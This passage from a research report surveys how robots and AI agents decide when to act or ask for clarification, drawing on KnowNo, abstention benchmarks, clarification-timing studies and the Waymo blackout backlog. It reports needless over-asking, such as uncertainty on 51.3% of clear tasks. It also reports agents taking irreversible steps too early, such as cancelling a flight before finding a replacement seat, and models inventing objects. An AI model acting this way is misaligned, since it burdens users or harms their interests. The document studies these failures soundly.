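KnowNo first turns planning into a multiple-choice question, because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length and so is a poor measure of confidence. KnowNo has the model write four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and adds E, "an option not listed here". It then asks the model which option is right and reads the token probability of each letter.

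These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo uses a statistical method called **conformal prediction** to decide which options to take seriously:

1. Collect calibration tasks from the setting where the robot will work, and record the right option for each. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. Note the score that the model gave to the right option in each task.
3. Choose a target success rate, such as 85%. Sort the N scores from highest to lowest, and use the score at position 0.85 × (N + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff.
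4. In a new task, keep every option that scores at least as high as the cutoff.
5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the person.

Ren and colleagues give the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. Suppose the model gives "plastic bowl" a score of 0.62, "metal bowl" 0.25, "both bowls" 0.08, and the remaining two options 0.05 between them. Suppose also that there are only 19 calibration tasks, and the five lowest scores for the right option were 0.35, 0.28, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.04. For a target of 85%, the cutoff is the 17th-highest score, 0.21, because 0.85 × 20 = 17.

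| Target success rate | Cutoff | Options that remain | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.35 | Plastic | Heats the plastic bowl |
| 85% | 0.21 | Plastic, metal | Asks which bowl |
| 95% | 0.04 | Plastic, metal, both | Asks, with a third choice |

The method works because of a simple fact about ranks. If the new task comes from the same mix as the 19 old ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 17 of those 20 places, it meets the cutoff, so the right option remains 85% of the time. (KnowNo sets the cutoff slightly lower than this, which keeps more options, to allow for an unlucky set of calibration tasks.)

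This argument holds even for a weak model. Such a model gives low scores to correct options, which lowers the cutoff, so more options remain and the robot asks more often. GPT-3.5, for instance, was biased toward the letters D and E. It still met the 85% target on a set of kitchen tasks, but it needed help with 86% of them, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

If a task has several steps, the right option has to remain at every step, so KnowNo scores each calibration sequence by its weakest step. Ren and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences. With a target of 75%, the arm completed 74% of the trials, up from 38% without help, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of the trials.

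### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees that the right option is usually among those the robot keeps. For the task to succeed, the person must also choose correctly, the text description of the scene must include the relevant objects, and the robot must be able to carry out the plan. In KnowNo's tests on a real kitchen robot, the plan was right 87% of the time but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, presumably because some movements failed.

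People's answers can also be unreliable. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, point out that KnowNo assumes the person always answers correctly. They designed short questions about a single visible feature, such as an object's color, and even these identified the right object only 88.5% of the time.

The guarantee is also an average over all tasks. If four-fifths of a robot's tasks involve spoons and the rest involve bottles, it could keep the right option in 95% of the spoon tasks and 45% of the bottle tasks and still reach 85% overall. The method does not account for how much worse it is to throw out the wrong bottle than to misplace a spoon.

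The guarantee stops applying when the setting changes, because the ranks are no longer equally likely. If an owner moves a robot from the kitchen to a garage full of unfamiliar tools, the model may score the right options lower, so that more of them miss the old cutoff. Nothing warns the robot that its cutoff is out of date. To restore the guarantee, someone has to collect and label new calibration tasks, which took Ren and colleagues 1.5 to 4 hours per set.

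A robot without the guarantee may still do well. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) tested KnowNo on 100 tasks with new objects and instructions. With a target of 85%, it reached 80% using GPT-3.5 and 85% using GPT-4. The shortfall with GPT-3.5 could easily be due to chance. When Derner moved rules unchanged to a factory arm and a delivery robot, KnowNo's rule, applied to repeated answers, was one of the two that did about as well as CATWAY. It did worse than CATWAY on household instructions (an average loss of 0.40 against 0.28).

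### Introspective planning

The guarantee doesn't limit needless questions, since a robot that asked about everything would satisfy it. Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo with GPT-4 on household tasks that included safety hazards, and found that it was uncertain about 51.3% of the unambiguous instructions.

A robot can also ask the wrong question. If the owner wants a soda and the remaining options are Coke, Sprite and an apple, the robot is right to ask but shouldn't mention the apple. Offering an unsafe option is a more serious mistake. In a test of only safety-critical instructions, 64% of KnowNo's sets of options included something unsafe. Jackson and Williams' experiments suggest that asking about such an option would make the robot seem willing to carry it out.

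In Liang and colleagues' method, **introspective planning**, the model reasons about similar cases before it scores the options. People first mark the valid options for a few hundred example tasks, and the model writes an explanation of why those options are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the system finds the three most similar examples and includes their explanations in the prompt. For example, if one explanation is that metal is dangerous in a microwave, a robot told to microwave "the bowl" can conclude that this means the plastic one, so it doesn't need to ask.

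| Method (GPT-4, 85% target where one applies) | Right option kept | Uncertain when the task was clear | Wrong when certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning alone | 96.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo could meet its target despite the 35.3% because it was certain in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. The last row is more surprising, since introspective planning did best without conformal prediction, when the model simply listed the options it considered valid. That version has no guarantee, but it still kept the right option 92% of the time with new objects and instructions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge the conformal version's weaker performance as a limitation. In this test, an owner who wanted the guarantee would have had to accept more needless questions and more mistakes.

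### When ten identical answers mislead

Derner found that a model's repeated answers rarely disagree. Depending on the configuration, all ten answers were identical for 74% to 98% of the household instructions used for calibration. A robot that uses agreement to measure confidence will therefore get ten identical answers most of the time, whether or not the model's judgment is sound.

This can hide real doubt. Without a reasoning step, the Gemma model unanimously labeled 199 of the household test instructions "clear", and 38 of those labels were wrong. (Derner notes that some of the "right" answers are themselves debatable.)

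To turn votes into probabilities, Derner adds a small allowance, ν, for each of the four kinds of instruction. If n of the ten answers are "clear", the probability of "clear" is (n + ν) / (10 + 4ν). The more often unanimous votes were wrong in the calibration data, the larger ν becomes. With CATWAY's loss matrix, a robot should act on a unanimous vote only if this formula gives more than 25/28, or 89.3%. If ν is too large for even a unanimous vote to pass that threshold, the robot never acts.

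For Gemma, the calibration data gave ν = 0.447, so a unanimous "clear" vote meant a probability of 88.6%. Every instruction with a unanimous vote gets the same figure, so a robot using only the vote would ask about all of them. This happened with both Gemma and Claude Haiku 5.5 when they answered without reasoning, and neither configuration carried out any clear instructions in any of the tests.

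On household instructions this caution did little harm, because many of the unanimous votes were wrong. With the factory arm and the delivery robot, however, all 42 of Gemma's unanimous "clear" votes were right, so it asked 42 needless questions. If ν had been slightly lower, at 0.398, the probability would have been 89.7% and the robot would have acted. Its average loss in those two settings would have been 0.039 instead of 0.271.

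CATWAY avoids this problem by using an eleventh response, in which the model rates from 0 to 1 how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the instruction is. These ratings can vary even when the vote doesn't. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, combines the ratings with the vote to produce the four probabilities. On the calibration data, this combination had an average loss of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for either the vote or stated probabilities alone. Combining the ratings with stated probabilities instead needs only two responses and had an average loss of 0.31.

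### Not knowing what is meant and not being able to do it

Suppose someone tells a robot to put a block in the hole "on my dominant-hand side". The robot may not know whether the person is left-handed. Or it may know that the person means the left hole but be unable to get the block into it. A clarification question solves only the first problem. KnowNo can't detect the second, because it assumes that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses.

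*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses both problems by predicting what the robot's movements would achieve. The robot's action model proposes ten movements, and another model predicts what the camera would see after each one. A vision-language model then describes each result in a sentence, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole." The system scores these descriptions and a "none of the above" option against the instruction, then uses conformal prediction to decide which to keep.

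If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot can't do the task with any movement it has found, and further questions won't help, so it asks the person to guide the arm by remote control and learns from the correction.

The model needs help to detect that it can't do something. If all ten movements put the block in the right-hand hole, a model asked directly will choose that hole with high confidence, because it has no other hole to choose. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list what the person might mean, estimate how likely each meaning is, and score the options separately for each meaning. If left and right are equally likely, "right hole" and "none of the above" each get about 50%. Both options remain, so the robot asks which hole the person means. If the person answers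 "left", only "none of the above" remains, and the robot requests physical help.

Simply telling the model to reason step by step before giving its probabilities didn't work as well. In some tests, the model found ambiguity almost everywhere and asked nearly every time.

Yuan and colleagues tested their system on a real robot arm that put a cup into one of two bins or inserted a block into one of two holes. Compared with an earlier method that didn't calibrate the model's confidence, the system raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, which is only three trials out of 20. It also required less physical help. In the cup task, a person had to intervene for 6% of the robot's time steps, compared with 10% when the person watched and stepped in at will. In the block task, the figures were 5% and 6%. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step, reasoning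 that answering is easier than guiding an arm.

This guarantee also requires that the written descriptions match what the movements would really do. It no longer holds once the robot learns something new, even if the room stays the same, because the robot then proposes different movements. Yuan and colleagues therefore recalibrate the system after each round of teaching.

### How often planners abstain without help

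All these methods add something to a language model. Yeke and colleagues measured what models do without such additions. Their RoboAbstention benchmark, published in May 2026, contains 6,069 instructions, and for every one the robot should abstain by asking, refusing or reporting a problem.

| Model | Share of instructions on which it abstained |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% |
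| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% |

The only model in the table designed for robots, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, went ahead with five out of six instructions. Across all six models, the abstention rate was highest when the object wasn't there (41.3%) and lowest when several objects matched the description (2.6%). GPT-5.4 didn't abstain on any of the 420 instructions where several objects matched. Its most common failure was to pick one plausible object and proceed, though in 430 cases it invented an object or target that wasn't in the image. With extra reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini abstained even less often, on 9.8% of instructions at the highest setting compared with 14.2% with no reasoning.

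Two features of the benchmark probably make the models look more reckless than they are. Its standard prompt tells the model to be "action-oriented" and to describe what it would do to complete the task, but doesn't mention that it may ask or refuse. The benchmark also fails a robot that is told to pick up "the red bowl" and takes either of two red bowls. Derner excluded choices between interchangeable tableware from his own tests because a sensible assistant would pick one.

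The prompt affects how often a model abstains. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, Yeke and colleagues added to the prompt a policy on when to abstain and one example for each of the benchmark's eight categories of problem. The abstention rate rose from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The policy alone accounted for most of the increase.

### Needless abstention

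The 93.6% score is hard to interpret because RoboAbstention contains no instructions that a robot should simply carry out, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The score would be much the same whether the new prompt helped the model recognize problems or made it cautious about everything.

How often a robot abstains on sound instructions would make a large difference to its owner. Suppose 10 out of every 100 instructions have a problem, and the robot abstains on nine of those 10. If it also abstains on 5% of the 90 sound instructions, the owner gets four or five needless interruptions. If it abstains on half of them, which is close to KnowNo's rate of 51.3%, the owner gets 45.

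*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for software agents, avoids this problem. It has 263 pairs of tasks in which one small change turns a task the agent should carry out into one it shouldn't. An agent gets credit only if it responds correctly to both, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models got fewer than half. Skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at abstaining. A robot benchmark could use the same design, for example by pairing an image of one bowl on a kitchen counter with an image of two.

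Newer models may do better on both benchmarks. Google DeepMind has since released Gemini Robotics ER 2, but nobody appears to have published RoboAbstention results for it or for other models released since May. The limited evidence on successive models doesn't show steady improvement. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's models followed instructions to place pieces. When they worked from images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 in 16.7% and the later GPT-5.5 in 6.2%.

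Some agents in Liu and colleagues' tests recognized the problem too late. In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. Agents cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat, and told the user, who was left without a booking. In 97 of the 263 pairs, the problem becomes apparent only after the agent has started work.

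## When in a task to ask, and what waiting for the answer costs

The agents that cancelled a flight before checking for a window seat could still have asked the user what to do afterwards, but no answer would have restored the booking. The value of information therefore depends on when the answer arrives. Asking also takes a person's time, and the robot may have to wait for a reply.

### How an answer loses value as the work proceeds

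Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, model this loss with a quantity they call commitment, the share of an agent's actions that depend on a fact it doesn't have. They assume the agent can't undo those actions, so an answer can improve only the rest of the work:

value of the answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − commitment at time t)

Suppose a robot has classified 20 bottles as old and is dropping them one by one down a garbage chute. If the owner had explained what "old" means before the first bottle fell, the explanation would have prevented a loss of 10. After five bottles, commitment is 25%, so the explanation is worth at most 7.5. After 15 bottles, it is worth at most 2.5.

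If the robot is putting bottles in a bag and doesn't know whether the bag goes in the trash or the recycling, the answer is just as useful when the bag is full as it was at the start. The bagging is the same either way, so it doesn't commit the robot to either bin.

The example measures commitment as a share of the whole task. Gulati and colleagues define it as a share of the actions taken so far, which is probably not what they intend. Under their definition, commitment would reach 100% after one bottle, because every action so far would depend on the meaning of "old". The formula would then give the answer no value, even with 19 bottles left.

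The formula gives only an upper limit, because the agent may also have to repair what it has already done. How fast the value of an answer falls should depend on what is missing. A missing goal, such as what the user wants produced, affects almost every later action, so the value of learning it should fall quickly. A missing input, such as which file holds the data, affects fewer steps, and the agent may find it by looking around. The agent may not notice a missing constraint, such as a spending limit, until it has broken it.

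### Supplying the missing fact early or late

To test these predictions, Gulati and colleagues used 84 task variants from LHAW, a collection in which other researchers had removed information from the instructions for software tasks. The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (short tasks using online tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work), and SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs). Four AI models worked on the MCP-Atlas tasks and three of them on the others, for more than 6,000 runs in total.

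The agents couldn't ask questions in these runs. Instead, a message supplied the missing fact, for example "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." It arrived after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. In other runs, the agent had full instructions from the start or never received the fact. The scores are the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

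| Missing fact | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, online tools | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, online tools | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, software repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, software repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
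| Constraint, software repair | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

With the online tools, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as knowing it from the start. By 30% most of the benefit had gone, and by 70% all of it had. In the task where the user wanted a CSV file, the models produced JSON unless told otherwise. When they were told halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

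Gulati and colleagues conclude that facts about inputs keep their value longer than facts about goals, until about the midpoint of the task, but the support for this is thin. With the online tools, an input supplied at 50% of the way through raised success from 0.33 to 0.36, a difference of about one case in 28. By 30%, inputs had also lost about three-quarters of their early benefit, much the same as goals. In software repair, goals kept more of their value than inputs did. At 90%, a goal still brought more than half of its early benefit and an input about a third.

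Clarification after the midpoint can still help, although the paper's abstract claims that any such clarification leaves the agent worse off than none at all. In the software repairs, a constraint supplied 90% of the way through the task gave a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 without it, and late goals and inputs helped too. The clearest case of harm was with the online tools, where success fell from 0.33 to 0.25 when the input was supplied at 90%, a difference of about two cases.

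The experiment may make late answers look better than they are, because some of the software repairs took a single action. In those repairs, all five messages arrived at the same point, so the "90%" message wasn't late. The office tasks don't resolve this doubt, because the agents succeeded at most 29% of the time even with full instructions. Still, the evidence offers no good reason for an agent to keep quiet about a problem it notices late.

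### When the models asked

In a separate test with the office tasks, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each model 100 times. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%. In the tasks with online tools, most of the damage from a missing goal would have occurred long before then.

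The prompt warned the models that the task might lack critical information and told them to ask for it, though the paper presents their behavior as natural. Without that warning they would presumably have asked less. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed only 3% of its runs, compared with Claude's 11%. The models differ in too many other ways to attribute this gap to their questions, and newer models may behave differently.

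### What changes when the agent has a body

A software agent can usually restore a file it has changed, but a robot often can't undo what it has done. So it is better to set a robot's deadline for asking a question by the next step it can't reverse than by a percentage of the task. For example, the robot could bag all 20 bottles on its best guess, then hold up the bag and ask about the bottles it was unsure about before going to the garbage chute.

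It is sometimes better for a robot to start work before asking, because, as Gulati and colleagues point out, an agent that asks too early may ask about something it was about to find out. In the office tasks, none of the actions before the 10% mark were wasted, since an agent has to open a browser whatever the user wants. Similarly, a robot has to go to the counter whatever "old" means. If it looks at the bottles before asking, it may find that they are all empty, dusty and past their dates, so it doesn't need to ask.

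In the experiment, the agent also got every answer without waiting or interrupting anyone. A robot in a kitchen may wait several minutes for an owner who is on the phone. It can use that time for work that fits every reading of the instruction, such as bagging the bottles that are old in every sense. Doing this work first doesn't make the answer less useful. When the robot runs out of such work, it needs a safe stopping point.

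### What a question takes from the person

*Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018) examines how much the timing of a robot's request matters to the person it interrupts. In the study, 42 people built wooden structures in a mock factory, with breaks in between. A mobile robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own building task. If participants ignored it, it left after two minutes.

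The robot entered and stopped at a distance before approaching. For a third of the participants, it approached after a random delay. For another third, a model estimated from the robot's camera whether the person was free, using cues such as posture, face direction and nearby objects. For the rest, a human operator watched the video and decided when the robot should approach.

| | Random delay | Model | Human operator |
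|---|---|---|---|
| Share of interruptions during building work | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Average time before approaching a busy person | 17 s | 46 s | 176 s |
| Median wait for help after asking a busy person | 48.2 s | 21.0 s | 12.4 s |
| Median number of requests ignored | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Median rating for timing and considerateness, out of 10 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

In these rows, "busy" means the person was building when the robot came in. Participants completed about the same number of tasks in all three groups, counting both their own and the robot's. The main benefits of better timing were that the robot spent less time standing beside someone who wasn't ready and that people thought better of it. The evidence for the human operator's advantage is stronger than for the model's, because the difference in waiting time between the model and the random delay could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

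The human operator shortened the robot's wait after asking by about 36 seconds, but kept it standing at a distance for almost three minutes before it asked. Banerjee and colleagues don't count those minutes as lost time, because the robot could have looked for help elsewhere. That is reasonable in a factory with many workers, but a household robot whose only possible helper is its owner would just get its answer later.

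Badly timed interruptions didn't reduce people's output, perhaps because the task was physical. Banerjee and colleagues note that interruptions on a computer screen do slow people down, whereas earlier studies of physical tasks found no such loss. The reason may be that a message can cover the work on a screen, while a robot beside a table leaves the work in view and the person can finish fitting a piece before turning around. If so, a robot that sends its questions to its owner's laptop may slow the owner down more than one that comes over and waits.

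In a later experiment, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) tested the question itself as well as its timing. *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* starts from the same trade-off, in which a robot's question helps it plan but may distract its teammate. Thirty people each walked to one of four goals in a room while memorizing a sequence of ten objects. The robot had to ask which goal the person had in mind so that it could fetch the right pen for that goal.

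Each person did 15 trials. The robot asked questions from 1.2 to 5 meters away, at the start or midway. It asked the person to name the goal, asked whether the goal contained a square, or guessed the goal and asked if the guess was right. Mannem and colleagues found no measurable effect on how well people remembered the objects, but in some conditions people felt that the robot was interrupting them.

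The same pattern appears, at least for performance, when one person watches several robots. In *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks* (Dahiya et al., 2023), 39 people monitored several remote robots and occasionally had to correct a robot's fault or deal with a message. Their performance didn't change significantly with the interruptions.

These experiments lasted minutes rather than months, and nobody in them was cooking dinner or looking after a child, so they don't show that questions do no harm. But they suggest that a designer who bases the penalty for a needless question on lost output will set it too low. The harm is mostly annoyance, and an annoyed owner may start ignoring the robot or answering without thinking.

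### When many robots share a few people

When one robot asks its only owner a question, the worst outcome is a slow answer. But if hundreds of robots depend on the same small staff, a question from one can delay the answers to all the others. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on December 20, 2025.

#### The San Francisco power outage

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services in the state, Waymo (2026) said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that a car sometimes first asks a remote staff member to confirm that it should go, and waits for an answer. This is an approval request in the terms used here, because the car has already chosen what to do.

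Some traffic lights lost power around noon, but Waymo's cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., the company began returning cars to its depot because some of its facilities had lost power. Around 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and the staff fell behind. Cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its taxi service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

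Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. According to Waymo, more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had nothing to do with dark traffic signals. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first public account, reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Neither account gives the number of crossings that a person had to confirm, so the 7,000 figure doesn't show how well the cars would have managed without asking.

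*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences, including 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, up from six the Saturday before. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to an active fire.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, so the people who needed the cars moved were waiting too. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so stopping new trips didn't clear the streets quickly. SFMTA acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

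#### How a queue grows

The companies don't release the figures needed to reconstruct the backlog. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that the senator asked seven companies in early 2026 how often their cars need remote help, and all seven refused to tell him. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) does report that about 70 staff are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars.

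Such an arrangement can fail quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 40 staff each need 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so together they clear 80 requests a minute. If 60 requests a minute come in, the staff keep up. If the traffic lights go out and the number doubles to 120, the backlog grows by 40 requests a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and a new request has to wait five minutes (400 ÷ 80) before anyone looks at it.

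If requests drop back to 60 a minute after the surge, the backlog shrinks by only 20 requests a minute, so the staff need another 20 minutes to clear it.

The surge may also make each request harder to answer, because the cars are blocking each other. If an answer takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the same 40 staff clear only about 53 requests a minute. After ten minutes, about 667 cars are waiting, and a new request waits twelve and a half minutes, two and a half times as long as it would with 30-second answers.

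The example leaves out that a car waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests from other intersections, which would slow the queue's growth. A real queue would therefore level off, but only once much of the fleet was waiting in it.

Each car in this situation may be making a sensible decision by its own standards. The loss matrix in Derner's CATWAY sets a fixed penalty for asking, as if someone were always there to answer. If a five-minute wait in traffic added 2 to that penalty and the other numbers stayed the same, the robot would act without asking when the probability that an action is safe exceeded 16/19 (84%), instead of 18/19 (95%).

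The arithmetic is correct, but few people would want a car to take greater risks at an intersection because the staff are busy. It would be better to give the car another option, such as pulling over to wait, or to reduce the number of questions.

#### Waymo's account and its critics

Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they worked well in smaller outages. It called this outage a unique challenge and said it was adapting the requests to the size of its fleet. In its filing, Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that needed to be addressed in the current rulemaking.

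In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the episode an "operational management failure" in dealing with many cars that needed help at once. This fits Waymo's description, in which the staff couldn't handle the requests even though the cars could handle dark traffic lights.

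In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith objects to where the cars waited. Engineers class a car as Level 4 if it can bring itself to a safe state without human help, and as Level 3 if it relies on a person to take over. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in Level 3. A live lane isn't what this report calls a safe stopping point, so a car that may need to ask about an intersection should have somewhere to wait before it gets there.

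Smith also speculates that the company sorted and assigned the requests badly, which could have caused longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Some taxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive can then waste the staff's time, because a car that gets permission to go can't move until the one in front does.

#### Fewer questions, and faster help

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that it can react sooner. It could also mark a whole region as having a blackout, which gives the cars the reason the lights are off, so they send fewer requests. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologized for the disruption at a city hearing in March and said it had also created a system for deciding which problems to deal with first.

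Marking a region probably matters most, because it replaces hundreds of questions with one piece of information. An owner does the same by telling a robot that "old" means empty for every bottle on the counter. In the invented example, halving the requests from 120 to 60 a minute would prevent the queue from forming, without extra staff. But if someone marked the wrong region, many cars would act on the same mistake, and fewer of them would check.

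Waiting for a person doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject advice from remote staff, but this car followed the advice.

Even after the improvements for blackouts, Waymo cars clogged streets on July 4, 2026, during the city's fireworks, which drew more than 100,000 visitors. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor reported that the manual overrides, which let emergency crews move a car, hadn't worked as designed. He asked the state for proof that the cars can handle large incidents.

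#### What regulators did in 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules in April. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules also set standards for remote staff, require companies to report immobilized cars, and allow the DMV to limit the size of a fleet.

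The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatchers who spent the outage on hold. But it applies to calls from emergency crews, not to the requests from cars that started the backlog. The DMV's power to limit fleets addresses the cause more directly, because more cars make more requests. To use that power well, the DMV would need to know how often the cars make requests, which the companies refused to tell the senator.

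On July 8, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, in a letter quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Later that month, Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the San Francisco Bay Area, proposed federal standards to keep the cars out of the crews' way, according to *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026).

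In August, the California Public Utilities Commission still allowed Waymo to expand in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and to start service in Sacramento and San Diego, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026). In November, the DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", but for a different reason. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the ban to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

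## Whether a request for an explanation should halt the robot

Waymo's cars held up traffic while they waited for answers to their questions. A robot may also have to decide whether to stop when someone asks it a question. Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying the olive oil to the sink to pour it out when its owner asks, "Why are you taking that one?" The robot can stop and explain, explain on the way, or pour out the oil and explain afterward. A **precedence rule** determines whether communication or action comes first when the two compete.

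### The argument for answering first

The case for stopping to answer goes like this:

1. The person asking may know something that should change what the robot does.
2. If the robot carries on while it answers, it may do something that no correction can undo.
3. Pausing is cheap and safe.
4. So the robot should pause and answer before it continues.

The argument works well for the olive oil because the owner may have meant only the empty bottles, nobody can recover oil from a drain, and a robot holding a closed bottle loses little by standing still for ten seconds. In other tasks, any of these three premises can fail.

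### When "why" is an objection

Bolden and Robinson (2011), in *Soliciting Accounts With Why-Interrogatives in Conversation*, argue that "Why did you do that?" both asks for information and challenges the other person, because the asker claims to know something about the event already. An owner who asks why the robot is taking the olive oil can see which bottle it has, and may already think it is the wrong one.

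The owner may also be undecided. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) timed how long 33 people took to say "stop" when they saw a robot making a mistake. To catch a mistake before the robot completes it, a person has to work out what the robot is doing and then notice that it conflicts with the goal. Someone who asks "why" may be between these two steps. They have seen the robot taking the bottle to the sink but don't know whether it has a good reason. If the robot replies, "Because it's dusty," they can object.

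Some why-questions are only requests for information. One participant surveyed by Wachowiak and colleagues wanted to know why the robot had put the tools where it did "so next time I can find them". Questions about the details of how the robot had carried out its task were the largest category in that collection, at 21.4%. But those participants had no running task to interrupt, and people standing next to a working robot might object more often.

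*Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (2025) counted real interruptions of a robot's speech, but not of its movements. People interrupted the robot 121 times in about 207 minutes of conversation. The researchers classed 92 of these interruptions (76%) as disruptive, 18 as agreement, nine as requests for clarification and two as offers of help. The 76% can't be used as an estimate for why-questions, but it suggests that people seldom interrupt a robot just to have something explained.

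### How soon an answer is due

People expect a quick answer to a question. Levinson, in *Natural Forms of Purposeful Interaction among Humans*, reports that the most common gap between speakers is only 100 to 200 milliseconds, in every language studied. Since a person needs at least 600 milliseconds to produce one word, listeners must predict how a question will end and start preparing their reply early. A longer gap is therefore a sign of trouble. If the robot says nothing until it has emptied the bottle, the owner will probably assume that it didn't hear or didn't understand.

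But a prompt reply doesn't have to be a full explanation. In one of Levinson's examples, a customer asks for a bottle of beer and the seller replies, "Are you twenty one?" This postpones the answer, but both people still expect one. A robot could likewise say, "One moment, I'll put this pan down first," and then explain. It shouldn't wait long, because a misunderstanding becomes much harder to repair once the conversation has moved on, as Levinson also notes.

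Robots don't need to match human timing exactly. According to Levinson, people adapt very well to partners with limited abilities, such as children and foreigners.

### What the robot can still undo

Continuing is dangerous only if the robot will reach an irreversible step before the person can hear the explanation and object. Suppose a robot is taking a bottle of oil to the sink to pour it out, and its owner asks why. The explanation takes five seconds, and the owner needs another three to say "No, keep it." If the sink is 20 seconds away, the robot can explain as it walks, and the oil is as safe as if it had stopped. If the robot is already tilting the open bottle, it should stop at once.

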